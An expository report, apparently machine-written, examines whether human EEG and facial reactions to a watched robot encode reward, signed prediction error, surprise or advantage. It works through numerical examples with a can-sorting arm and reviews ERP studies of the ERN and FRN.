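# What human reactions to a watched agent encode: reward, surprise or prediction error

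## Reading a spectator's reaction: the problem and the basic concepts

People frown, nod or laugh as they watch a machine work, and electrodes on their scalp can record a change in voltage within a few tenths of a second of a mistake. For more than a decade, researchers in robotics and brain-computer interfaces have trained programs to convert such reactions into a signal the machine can learn from, so that a spectator teaches it without pressing a button or even meaning to. These researchers have not settled which quantity the signal measures.

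In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues had people watch a robot arm sort objects on a table. The arm earned two dollars for each aluminium can it put in the recycling bin and lost one dollar for any other object, and the spectator's pay depended on the score. Suppose the arm lifts a can but drops it halfway, and the can rolls off the table. The spectator frowns, and a program that receives video of her face has to turn the frown into a signal the arm can use.

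She may have disliked the result, since the can did not reach the bin and the two dollars were not earned. She may have thought the arm made a poor choice by gripping the can by its slippery rim when it could have gripped it around the middle. Or she may not have expected a drop after watching ten clean deliveries, in which case her brow might have moved at any unexpected event, even a welcome one.

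Each reading calls for a different training signal. If the frown is about the result, the program should assign a low reward to a can on the floor and let the arm learn which movements lead there. If it is about the choice, the program should make that grip less likely in that situation, unless the can was so greasy that even the best available grip would have failed. If the frown only marks surprise, it doesn't show whether what happened was good or bad, and a program that treats it as punishment will train the arm to avoid anything new, including improvements. Another complication is that a spectator who has already seen nine drops may not frown at the tenth, even though the result is the same.

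The field's definitions contain the same ambiguity. *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a field study of a coffee-making robot, defines a robot error as a mismatch between what the robot does and the user's mental picture of the interaction. Taken literally, that would count a robot doing better than anyone expected as an error. *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification* describes the brain's error response as a reaction to "perceived wrongdoing or unexpected events", which are two different things.

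### States, actions, rewards and values

In this report, an observer is a person who watches an agent act but does not control it. The agent may be a robot, a program or another person. Most systems that use observers' reactions rely on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score.

At every time step the agent finds itself in a state, which for the sorting arm means the position of its joints and of each object on the table. It takes an action, such as one motor command, and receives a reward: +2 when a can lands in the bin, −1 when something else does, 0 at all other times. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent does not aim at the next reward alone but at the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

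G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

With γ at 0.9, a can that reaches the bin on the third step from now contributes 0.81 × 2, or 1.62. The agent cannot know its return in advance, so it uses the value of a state, V(s), which is the average return it can expect from that state if it follows its policy. If the arm, once it holds a can, delivers it on that schedule three times in four and otherwise earns nothing, the value of holding a can is about 1.2. The action value, Q(s, a), is the average return if the agent first takes action a in that state and then follows its policy. The advantage is Q minus V, and it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

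Reward is assigned to an event, while value depends on what the agent is likely to do next. The observer's expectation differs from both because it is her own forecast, which may be badly wrong. For example, an observer who thinks the arm is a finished product expects nearly every can to arrive, even if only three in four do.

Observers are of practical interest because useful reward functions are hard to write. A designer can easily specify "+2 for a can in the bin", but an untrained robot arm almost never gets a can there by accident, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Richer reward functions that score partial progress take expertise and much tuning. A person watching can assess the attempt while it is still going on. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) divides the ways of conveying that assessment into three kinds. Explicit feedback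 is a button press or a simple spoken judgement, implicit feedback comes through social cues such as facial expression and tone of voice, and intrinsic feedback comes from biological signals, especially brain signals. This report covers implicit and intrinsic feedback.

### What a reaction decoder does

A reaction decoder is a trained model that takes a stretch of recorded human response and estimates some quantity about the agent's behaviour. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical one. Observers watched a simulated robot drive through a room towards a goal, taking one action every 1.5 seconds, while 64 electrodes recorded electrical activity at the scalp. The decoder classified the 0.8 seconds of signal after each action as error or no error. The researchers took the correct answers for training from a path-planning algorithm,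 counting any move that differed from the best move as an error. On test data the decoder was right 55 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the person.

Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, uses a very similar network, which also estimates the probability p of an error. Kim then sets the reward to 1 − p and adds it to the rewards from the task itself. Akinola and colleagues had deliberately chosen instead to treat the decoder's output as evidence of whether an action was right in its state, and trained a separate model to predict that. Kim's training recordings came from twelve people who had watched a robot violate the behaviour they expected. So in two projects with nearly the same decoder, the output stands for the quality of an action, a reward and a broken expectation. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement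 learning for robot behavior* (2026) simultaneously feeds one brain signal, a blood-oxygen response measured with light, into the reward, the action value and the priority with which the program revisits an experience.

These decoders take only the spectator's response as input, not the scene. Cui and colleagues left out task state and action so that they could move the decoder to another task. A decoder given the scene would soon learn that a can in the bin is worth two dollars, and would then hardly use the face. It would score well in training but be useless for a robot that loads dishwashers. Leaving out the scene also lets researchers collect training data on any task where correct answers are easy to get. Akinola and colleagues suggest calibrating on a simpler task, such as one in a smaller room, before the observer watches the real task.

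The drawback is that the decoder has no record of what came before. It gives the same estimate for the first can on the floor as for the fortieth, unless the face or the brain signal differs between the two cases.

### Signals from the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage at the scalp with millisecond precision, but the response to a single event is small compared with the brain's other activity. Experimenters therefore repeat the event many times, align the recordings to the moment it occurs and average them. Activity unrelated to the event is positive on some trials and negative on others, so averaging reduces it. If that activity is independent from trial to trial, a hundred repetitions reduce it tenfold. The resulting average is called the event-related potential (ERP).

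Skukies, Schepers and Ehinger (2025), in *Brain responses vary in duration-modeling strategies and challenges*, illustrate the method with the oddball task, in which people watch for a rare target among frequent distractors. After averaging, the responses to targets and distractors differ at around 350 ms. But people press the button for a distractor about 430 ms after it appears, while the brain's response to the stimulus lasts more than 600 ms, so the average mixes the response to the stimulus with activity from the button press. Averaging also assumes that the brain responds the same way on every trial. These problems are harder to handle when a robot moves continuously. In the navigation study, the 1.5-second pause between actions was meant to keep one response from overlapping the next.

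Researchers name the peaks and troughs of an ERP by their sign, their timing and the event that sets them off. Four names recur.

| Component | Event it follows | Usual window | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related negativity (ERN) | the person's own wrong response | about 50–100 ms | negative, front and centre of the scalp |
| Error positivity (Pe) | the same response, after the ERN | about 200–500 ms | positive, centre and back |
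| Feedback-related negativity (FRN) | news of an outcome | about 200–350 ms | negative, front and centre |
| P300 | a rare or relevant stimulus | around 300 ms or later | positive, centre and back |

The time windows are approximate. In *Errare machinale est*, a review of a decade of work on machines that use these signals, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) place the FRN at 200 to 300 ms, while *EEG activity represents the correctness of perceptual decisions trial-by-trial* reports a peak between 250 and 350 ms. Several studies connect the Pe with a person's awareness of having made the error. Poole and Lee associate the P300 with surprise, attention and the updating of context, and it grows as the target becomes rarer. All four signals are described from averages over many trials, but a decoder classifying the reaction to one dropped can has only a single noisy trial, which helps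 to explain accuracies like those of Akinola and colleagues.

Engineers usually group the components as the error-related potential, or ErrP. They obtain it by subtracting the average response to correct events from the average response to errors. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) warns that some peaks left after the subtraction may be unrelated to error. Errors often make up only 20 to 40 per cent of events in these experiments, so the subtraction also compares rare events with common ones. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the response persists, with a lower amplitude, when errors occur 40 or 50 per cent of the time, so rarity contributes to the response but does not fully account for it.

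Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2022), in *Error-related potentials*, distinguish four types by situation:

- A response ErrP follows a person's own slip, recognised at once, in a task that demands speed.
- A feedback ErrP arises when the person learns that an earlier choice was wrong.
- An interaction ErrP arises when an interface does something other than what its user intended.
- An observation ErrP arises when somebody watches another person or a machine make a mistake.

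Strictly speaking, only the observation type is an observer's response. The user of an interface has just given a command and knows exactly what should follow, whereas an observer has to guess what the agent is about to do. Chavarriaga and colleagues note that the response also tends to be smaller in people who monitor a device than in people who control it.

Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues also looked for a fixed set of waveform components for each type in their review and did not find one. In the studies they tabulate, people watching a cursor produced a positive peak at 200 ms, a negative one at 260 ms and another positive one at 330 ms, while people watching a robot produced only a positive peak at 300 ms and a negative one at 400 ms. Some of the variation may come from the recording set-up. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026),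 the error trials show the textbook shape, negative near 200 ms and positive near 300 ms, but participants pressed a button only on error trials, so some of the difference between error and correct trials may be the brain's preparation of a finger movement.

### Signals from the face

The Facial Action Coding System is the standard vocabulary for describing facial expressions. It breaks each expression down into numbered action units, which are visible movements produced by particular muscles. The spectator's frown is mainly action unit 4, the lowering of the brow. Units 1 and 2 are the raising of the inner and outer brow, unit 12 is the upward pull of the lip corners, and unit 6 is the raising of the cheeks. The codes describe only movement, so a lowered brow gets the same code whether it comes from anger, effort or bright sunlight. This neutrality makes the codes useful as decoder input.

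Labeling video frame by frame takes human coders a great deal of time, so most projects use software. Cui and colleagues used OpenFace 2.0, which gives the presence and strength of each action unit and the position and rotation of the head for every frame. Because a nod is an oscillation, they processed head movement separately, subtracting the person's running average pose and computing the frequency of the remaining movement.

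Software that detects facial movements makes many mistakes. In *OpenFace 3.0*, Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025) report that the new version scored 60 and 62 per cent on two standard sets of labelled video, while version 2.0 scored 50 and 53. The measure balances false alarms against misses. In *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems*, Namba, Sato and colleagues (2021) tested three tools on posed expressions, YouTube clips and filmed conversations, using a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. OpenFace 2.0 averaged 0.81 on the posed expressions and 0.72 on the other two sets. The pull of the lip corners, which makes a smile, was the only movement for which all three tools scored above 0.80 on the YouTube clips and conversations. This is a problem for anyone building a decoder, because Cui and colleagues found that smiles, though common in their recordings, had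 no strong link to either good or bad events.

Facial reactions also differ from EEG responses in their timing. The brain's response to a mistake starts at a known moment and is largely over within about half a second. The facial reactions that Cui and colleagues recorded tended to fall between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, since people can see a crash coming and may keep grimacing after it happens. The sorting arm received a new motor command every 25 ms, so about 250 commands fit into that span, and the researchers suspected that people respond to whole movements, such as picking up the wrong object. Outside the laboratory, people may not be reacting to the agent at all. The visitors whom Stiber and colleagues filmed, for example, also reacted to one another and to their phones.

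A decoder trained on one task and one group of observers captures how those people responded given what they expected, but its input does not include their expectations. When the task changes, or when new observers expect more or less of the agent, the same behaviour may draw a different response, which will shift the decoder's estimate.

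## Computing the candidate quantities for the same event

Suppose the sorting arm now makes only one attempt with one can. It earns +2 if the can reaches the bin and −1 if it does not, and the task then ends, so there are no later rewards to discount. Two people watch. Observer A has seen a polished demonstration film and gives the arm a 0.9 chance of success. Observer B has seen an earlier prototype fumble all morning and gives it 0.2. The numbers are made up, but one can is enough to distinguish the candidate quantities.

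### Reward and signed prediction error

The reward r is the simplest candidate because it doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. A can in the bin is worth +2 and a can on the floor −1 for both observers, assuming both want the arm to score. Cui and colleagues ensured this by tying the spectators' pay to the score. The signs would be reversed for someone who had bet against the arm.

The reward prediction error is r − E, where E is the value the observer expected before the event. If she gives success the probability p, then

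E = 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which comes to 1.7 for A and −0.4 for B. When the can lands in the bin, the prediction error is +0.3 for A and +2.4 for B. When it ends up on the floor, the error is −2.7 for A and −0.6 for B. The success is therefore eight times as big a piece of good news for B, and the failure four and a half times as big a piece of bad news for A. The arm's true success rate does not appear in this formula, and neither does any estimate the arm's software may keep of its own chances.

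Most researchers subtract the expected outcome from the received one, so a positive error means the outcome was better than expected. The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* reverses the subtraction, so combining labels from several projects requires checking which convention each one uses.

The observer's expectation also changes. In the standard learning model, which Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger (2017) describe in *Developmental Changes in Learning* for both experienced and observed outcomes, a person corrects her forecast after each event by a fraction α of the error. With α at 0.2, one success raises B's expected value from −0.4 to 0.08, so the next success produces an error of +1.92. After the arm succeeds ten times in a row, another success produces an error of only +0.26, although the reward is still +2.

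### Surprise

Surprise is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the observer gave to the event that occurred. An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit. A success has a surprise of 0.15 bits for A and 2.32 for B, and a failure has 3.32 for A and 0.32 for B. All four values are positive because the formula doesn't take into account whether the event was welcome.

The belief is again the observer's, and researchers usually have to reconstruct it. *A Model-Based Approach to Trial-By-Trial P300 Amplitude Fluctuations* computes p from the sequence of stimuli the person has already seen, as does *Pupil dilation offers a time-window on prediction error*. Such a model would assign A and B the same p if they had seen the same sequence, unless the modeller also estimated their prior beliefs.

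Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 formulas for surprise, all of which depend on the surprised person's beliefs. They call two measures indistinguishable when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, because both then explain any result equally well. One of these measures, the state prediction error, is 1 − p. It rises whenever −log₂ p rises, so no recording can be evidence for one over the other.

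The unsigned reward prediction error, |r − E|, is generally a different quantity from surprise. In the can task, though, it equals 3(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome that occurred, so its four values (0.3, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.7) fall in the same order as the four surprise values (0.15, 0.32, 2.32 and 3.32). An experiment with two outcomes and fixed stakes can't distinguish a response that follows the size of the prediction error from one that follows surprise.

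A third outcome separates them. Suppose the arm sometimes puts the can back on the table unharmed, which is worth +0.5, and each observer gives this a probability of 0.1, taking 0.05 from success and 0.05 from failure. Because +0.5 is halfway between the other two rewards, the expected values stay at 1.7 and −0.4. When the arm puts the can back, both observers have a surprise of 3.32 bits and a reward of +0.5, but the prediction error is −1.2 for A and +0.9 for B. An observer who thought success and failure equally likely would have a prediction error of zero but the same surprise of 3.32 bits.

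*An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues, 2012) uses three conditions that any signal of reward prediction error has to meet. The signal must differ between better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes, its size must vary with how likely the outcome was, and it must be the same for all fully expected outcomes. Surprise fails the first condition because a success and a failure that each had a probability of 0.2 both have a surprise of 2.32 bits, while their prediction errors are +2.4 and −2.4. Reward fails the second and third because it is +2 or −1 however likely the outcome was. Prediction error, r − E, meets the third condition because it is zero for both a certain success and a certain failure.

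Some of the other formulas measure how much an event changes the observer's beliefs. Two people may both give the arm a 0.9 chance of success, one after ten attempts and the other after a thousand. The next failure carries 3.32 bits for each. If they simply keep count, the first person's estimate drops to 0.82 and the second person's hardly moves. Bayesian surprise measures this change, so it is larger for the first person. Modirshanechi and colleagues also list a confidence-corrected surprise, which reflects the opposite intuition, that a broken expectation should surprise a confident person more. In this report, surprise means −log₂ p unless the text says otherwise.

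### Advantage, for an ideal policy and for the current one

The quantities so far concern the outcome, but a spectator may instead be judging the choice. Suppose the arm can take a can around the middle, by the rim or by the ring pull, and that these grips succeed 80, 50 and 10 per cent of the time. Their action values Q are then 1.4, 0.5 and −0.7. No observer's belief enters these figures, which follow from the physics of the grips and the rewards. (In a task with several steps they would also depend on how the agent behaves afterwards.)

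The advantage, A = Q − V, has to be measured against a particular policy, because V depends on how often that policy picks each action. An ideal policy always takes the middle grip, so its V is 1.4. Measured against that policy, the middle grip has an advantage of 0, the rim −0.9 and the ring pull −2.1. No action can have a positive advantage over an ideal policy. Akinola and colleagues in effect used this advantage, reduced to two values, when they counted every departure from the path planner's best move as an error.

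An action's advantage is measured against the agent's current policy, so the same action can be good at one stage of training and bad at another. An untrained arm that nearly always goes for the ring pull has a V of about −0.7, which gives the rim grip an advantage of +1.2. Once the arm has learned to take cans around the middle, the rim grip has an advantage of −0.9. The middle grip's advantage shrinks towards zero as the arm adopts it, because an action that the policy always picks cannot be better than the policy's average.

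In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's feedback depends on the current policy in this way. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing green squares, rating each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third it always took the same safe but roundabout route. On average, people who had seen the bad dog rated the first step of that route +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the passable dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good dog.

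The change of sign fits an advantage over the current policy. The rating of −18.3 fits less well, because a dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of about zero. Such a low rating looks more like a comparison with the ideal route. These participants were also teaching, and teachers may exaggerate for effect, which spectators are less likely to do when they frown.

MacGlashan and colleagues also note that a trainer has no direct access to the learner's policy and has to estimate it by watching. So although the definition of advantage does not include the observer's belief, a person's judgment of advantage depends on that belief.

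### A good choice with bad luck

If the arm takes the can around the middle, the best grip it has, and the can slips, the reward is −1. The prediction error is −2.7 for A and −0.6 for B. The advantage over the ideal policy is 0 because no better action was available.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give a formula that separates the two parts of such an outcome. They treat chance as the move of a second, imaginary agent called nature, and prove that the return of any sequence of states and actions splits up as

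G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [A(s_t, a_t) + γB(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

where A is the advantage of each action (skill), and B is the value of the state that nature picked minus the average value of the states it could have picked (luck). For one undiscounted attempt with the can, this reduces to

r = V + (Q − V) + (r − Q)

With the ideal policy as the reference, the slip gives −1 = 1.4 + 0 − 2.4, so the whole shortfall from the expected 1.4 is due to bad luck. If the arm takes the can by the rim and succeeds anyway, the sum is 2 = 1.4 − 0.9 + 1.5. The poor choice of grip subtracts 0.9, and good luck more than offsets it by adding 1.5.

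A prediction error measured from V therefore reflects both skill and luck. Over many attempts the luck averages out. If the arm's software uses the correct V of 1.4, its prediction errors for the middle grip are +0.6 in four attempts out of five and −2.4 in the fifth. They average zero, which is the middle grip's advantage.

An observer's errors instead average out to Q − E. For the middle grip that is −0.3 for A and +1.8 for B, and for the rim grip it is −1.2 and +0.9. Averaging over repeated attempts removes the effect of luck but not the effect of the observer's misjudgement of the arm. Each observer's average error is still 0.9 higher for the middle grip than for the rim grip, but a fixed threshold at zero would label both grips bad based on A's errors and both good based on B's.

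An observer who knows something about grips may react in two stages. Bolenz and colleagues write the prediction error for a task with several steps as

δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

so an error arises whenever the forecast changes, even before any reward. Suppose A sees the arm reach for the rim and lowers her estimate of success from 0.9 to 0.5. Her expected value falls from 1.7 to 0.5, an error of −1.2 at the moment of the grip. If the can then reaches the bin, there is a second error of +1.5. Her first reaction is a rough judgement of the choice and her second a response to luck, and a recording that covers both would show a sum of +0.3. Some of the facial reactions that Cui and colleagues recorded came before the event, and these may belong to the first stage.

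### Observational prediction errors in learning research

Psychologists who study how people learn by watching one another have their own names for two of these quantities. *Neural mechanisms of observational learning* (Burke, Tobler and colleagues, 2010) introduced both. In the experiment, a person watched another player choose between two abstract patterns, then chose between the same patterns herself. One pattern gave a good result 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent.

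The observational outcome prediction error is the outcome the other player receives minus the value that the observer attaches to the chosen option:

δ_obs = r_obs − Q(s, a)

It has the same form as r − E, except that the observer already knows which option the player chose.

The observational action prediction error is

δ_act = 1 − P(a | s)

where P is the probability of the choice that the other player made. Burke's *Supporting Information* gives the starting case: before any learning each pattern has a probability of 0.5, so the first choice produces an error of 0.5 whichever pattern it is. Burke and colleagues leave this error unsigned because a movement is neither rewarding nor punishing in itself. In the terms of the taxonomy it is a state prediction error applied to an action, that is, surprise at what the agent did and not at how things turned out.

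Burke and colleagues compute P from the observer's own values for the two options, with a rule (the softmax) that gives higher-valued options higher probabilities. Bolenz and colleagues accordingly describe the error as the probability that the observer would not have made that choice herself. This assumes that people predict others by imagining their own decision. Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026), in *Deciding to simulate*, found that this holds only for some agents. They biased participants' attitude to risk and then asked them to predict the choices of three agents. The bias carried over to predictions for the risk-averse and the average agent, but not for the risk-seeking one.

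The difference could be large with a robot. If an observer would never pick up a can by its rim but has seen the arm do so fifty times, her action prediction error is large by Burke's formula and almost zero if P is her forecast of the arm. The second reading is closer to the one in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025), which studied mice and their own movements. In that paper, the error depends on how regularly an action has followed a given cue, and is unaffected by the outcome or the action's predicted value. This report uses the observer's forecast of the agent as P.

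The outcome error is similarly ambiguous. Joiner, Piva and colleagues (2017), in *Social learning through prediction error in the brain*, define it as the other's actual reward minus "other's expected reward", which could mean the reward the observer expects the other to get or the reward the other expects. If a robot estimates its own chances, both versions can be computed, and they may differ.

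### Where the quantities agree

In the table, both observers expect the arm to take the can around the middle with probability 0.9 and by the rim with probability 0.1. Neither thinks the grip matters, so their forecasts of success stay at 0.9 and 0.2. The advantage is relative to the ideal policy.

| Event and observer | Reward | Prediction error | Surprise at outcome (bits) | Advantage | Action prediction error | Agreement |
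|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle grip succeeds, A | +2 | +0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.1 | Reward and prediction error positive; prediction error and surprise small |
| Middle grip succeeds, B | +2 | +2.4 | 2.32 | 0 | 0.1 | Reward and prediction error positive; prediction error and surprise large |
| Middle grip slips, A | −1 | −2.7 | 3.32 | 0 | 0.1 | Reward and prediction error negative; prediction error and surprise large |
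| Middle grip slips, B | −1 | −0.6 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.1 | Reward and prediction error negative; prediction error and surprise small |
| Rim grip succeeds, B | +2 | +2.4 | 2.32 | −0.9 | 0.9 | Reward and prediction error positive, advantage negative; both kinds of surprise large |
| Rim grip slips, A | −1 | −2.7 | 3.32 | −0.9 | 0.9 | All signed quantities negative; both kinds of surprise large |

Sizes are comparable only within a column because the units differ. Reward and prediction error have the same sign in every row because the game has one good outcome and one bad one. The can that goes back on the table breaks that pattern. When A watches the middle grip succeed and then the rim grip slip, every column changes in the direction expected when something goes wrong, so recordings of only those two kinds of event would fit all five candidates.

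## What brain responses to a person's own outcomes encode

Roboticists took the idea that the brain supplies a ready-made reward signal from laboratory studies in which people pressed a wrong button or lost their own money. The participants were not watching an agent, but anyone who builds a reaction decoder faces a question that psychologists have used these studies to argue over for more than two decades, which is whether the scalp response follows a signed prediction error or only surprise.

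### The reinforcement-learning theory

Psychologists already knew the ERN, which peaks about 80 ms after a wrong button press, when Miltner, Braun and Coles found in 1997 that news alone could produce a similar negativity. Their participants pressed a button when they thought one second had passed, and a signal that the estimate was off drew a negative voltage although the movement was over. Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, attributed both responses to a single mechanism:

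1. The basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, keep a running forecast of how well things will turn out. Whenever the forecast changes, they produce the error δ defined in the previous section.
2. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain carry this error to the cortex. They fire more when events turn out better than forecast and less when events turn out worse.
3. The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, receives the signal. Several brain systems compete to control movement, and this region lets one of them through. The error trains it to select the system that does best at the task.
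4. Dopamine normally holds back certain neurons in this region. When the supply dips, they become more active, and their combined activity reaches the scalp as a negative voltage.

The evidence for the second step comes from Schultz and colleagues' recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first the neurons fired when a reward arrived. After training, they fired at the light that signaled the reward, and if the reward then failed to come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

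If the theory is right, the negativity should appear at the earliest moment that reveals a loss. Holroyd and Coles tested this with 15 people, who saw a picture on each trial, pressed the left or right button and then won or lost one cent. For some pictures, one button always won and the other always lost. For others the result was random, and for the rest it depended only on the picture. A 600 ms deadline made people occasionally press the wrong button even when they knew the right one.

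The formula from the previous section, r = V + (Q − V) + (r − Q), shows when each kind of loss gives the participant new information. The prediction errors in the table below are calculated for a participant who has learned the task and presses the right button 79 per cent of the time, the average for the second half of each block. The voltages are Holroyd and Coles's measurements for bad outcomes minus those for good ones, averaged over whole blocks.

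| How the participant loses a cent | Error at the press (cents) | Error at the feedback (cents) | Voltage after the press | Voltage after the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button, where one button always wins | −1.58 | 0 | −6.4 µV | −1.5 µV |
| Random result | 0 | −1 | −0.4 µV | −4.1 µV |
| Picture that always loses | 0 | 0 | −1.7 µV | −2.6 µV |

The negativity moved from the feedback to the press when the press already revealed the outcome, as the theory requires. The error at the press, Q − V, is the advantage of the action over the participant's own policy, so on this theory the ERN measures how good the choice was, and the FRN measures whatever error remains once the result is known. The last row fits less well, because the model predicted almost no response to pictures with a fixed result by the end of a block, but participants still showed −3.1 µV after the press and −1.5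 µV after the feedback. Every stake was one cent, so the experiment could not show whether the response grows with the size of the reward.

### Rival accounts: surprise, salience and quantity

The feedback-related negativity (FRN) may follow any unexpected event. Oliveira and colleagues (2007) asked participants to judge whether their own response had been correct and then told them the truth. An FRN followed unexpected news of being either right or wrong, as Huang and Yu (2014) recount in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*. On this view, losses usually draw the larger response only because they are more salient, meaning more likely to seize attention. Alexander and Brown's predicted response–outcome model offers a mechanism. As Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021) summarise it in *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during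 reward processing*, the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, controls behaviour by tracking salient, unexpected outcomes, whether good or bad.

Results with punishments also challenged Holroyd and Coles's account. Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013) gave people either money or electric shocks to the finger. The voltage was more negative when an expected reward failed to arrive than when an unexpected one came, as Holroyd and Coles would predict. But it was also more negative when an expected shock failed to arrive, which is a good outcome. Talmi and colleagues concluded that the FRN reflects a prediction error about salience.

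Huang and Yu found the same pattern with money alone. Fifteen people saw a pie chart showing the odds of the coming result, 70 or 30 per cent. In some trials they then learned whether they had won 10 to 39 yuan, and in others whether they had lost 10 to 39 yuan. From 200 to 320 ms after they saw the result, the voltage averaged 0.32 µV when no money changed hands and 2.07 µV when some did. The difference was larger for losses (2.42 µV) than for wins (1.08 µV). Huang and Yu proposed that the response sorts outcomes into more or less than expected, regardless of whether more is better.

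Suppose a participant has a 70 per cent chance of losing 10 yuan and loses nothing. Her expected value was −7, so her reward prediction error is +7. If only the size of the outcome counts, and not whether it is a gain or a loss, she expected 7 and got 0, an error of −7. The outcome had a 30 per cent chance, so its surprise is 1.74 bits. Had the 10 yuan been a possible win, both errors would have been −7, so an experiment that only offers wins cannot separate the two accounts. Most FRN experiments use money rather than pain or another punishment that a person feels directly, and losing money may work as a missing reward.

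### Fifty-five data sets in one window

By 2015 the published results on Holroyd and Coles's theory conflicted. Among the experiments that varied the size of the reward, six found the predicted effect on the FRN, eight found none and three found the opposite. In *A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs*, Sambrook and Goslin suspected that the results differed because laboratories measured the FRN differently. Some had used a peak, some a difference between peaks and some an average over an interval, and some of the intervals did not overlap.

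Sambrook and Goslin therefore ignored the reported statistics. They traced the voltage curves from published figures, obtained the original recordings where they could, and measured all 55 data sets in the same way. Twenty-nine had varied the size of the reward and 26 its likelihood. They tested whether the gap between the curves for bad and good outcomes widens as the prediction error grows. A response to surprise alone would shift both curves equally, leaving the gap unchanged.

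Between 228 and about 340 ms after the feedback, the voltage gap between good and bad outcomes grew from 1.52 µV for small stakes to 2.20 µV for large ones, and from 1.56 µV for likely outcomes to 3.10 µV for unlikely ones. This is strong evidence against surprise as the whole explanation. But bigger stakes also made the voltage more positive for good and bad outcomes alike, most strongly at 322 ms, and so did rarer outcomes, most strongly at 426 ms. These unsigned effects were about twice as large as the widening of the gap.

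The gap also depended on participants' control over the outcome. It widened by 2.47 µV when they could apply a rule that affected the result, by 0.88 µV when they guessed and by 0.07 µV when they had nothing to do. The exact figures are uncertain because ten of the twelve data sets in the first group came from the same two researchers, and only five data sets came from passive tasks. Sambrook and Goslin excluded experiments in which participants watched someone else perform.

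### The effect of having a choice

The passive results suggest that Talmi's shock results can be reconciled with Holroyd and Coles if the response depends on whether participants make choices. Stewardson and Sambrook, in *Reward, salience and agency in event related potentials*, point out that four studies with shocks, noise or bitter tastes had supported salience, and in all of them participants passively received the outcomes. Two studies with pain had found the normal polarity, and in both the participants made choices. Huang and Yu's participants also made no choices and only pressed a key to confirm which result they had seen.

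To compare active and passive conditions within the same people, Stewardson and Sambrook recorded 45 students under four conditions. The outcome at stake was either a win of two pence or a burst of unpleasant noise. In the active blocks, the students learned by trial and error which of two keys gave the better result more often. In the passive blocks, they only watched the symbols that announced the results.

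When students chose, bad results produced a more negative voltage than good ones, from 210 to 270 ms for money and from 270 to 320 ms for noise. When they did not choose, the money effect remained, but the noise effect was no longer significant. Stewardson and Sambrook infer that two responses overlap: a strong one that follows the sign of the prediction error when people act, and a weaker, earlier one that follows salience whether they act or not. The two add up for money but cancel at first for noise, which would explain why the noise effect starts later. The passive noise condition did not show the full reversal that Talmi and others had reported, so this explanation accounts for only part of the conflict. It is still a reason for caution in interpreting observers' responses, since an observer never controls the outcome.

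The same analysis found no effect of the size of the prediction error in the FRN window. An effect of size appeared later, from about 300 ms and further back on the head, but only for results that were better than expected. Stewardson and Sambrook also describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2020) reversed the polarity of the FRN for monetary losses by telling participants to concentrate on predicting accurately. The normal polarity returned when the instructions stressed reward, so what the response tracks depends on the person's goal.

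### Separating the errors trial by trial

Averages over conditions can't show whether the gap comes from one signed response or several unsigned ones. Hoy and colleagues recorded 32 people who had to press a button exactly one second after a light began to move around a ring. A target zone showed how large a timing error would still count as a win, and the program adjusted the zone so that people won about 83 per cent of the easy trials and 18 per cent of the hard ones. Wins and losses could therefore each be expected or surprising. On 12 per cent of trials the feedback was neutral, which was a disappointment in an easy block and a relief in a hard one.

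Hoy and colleagues used each person's results to estimate their chance of winning for any given target zone. From this they calculated the expected value of every trial, the signed prediction error, its unsigned size and the probability of the outcome. They then measured how well each predicted the voltage at every moment from 50 to 500 ms. The signed error had its strongest effect at 216 ms, at the front of the head. The effect of its unsigned size peaked at 308 ms, further back, and that of the probability at 380 ms, at the front again. Models built on prediction errors fitted the voltages better than models that used only the outcomes, which counts against plain reward as the quantity behind the response.

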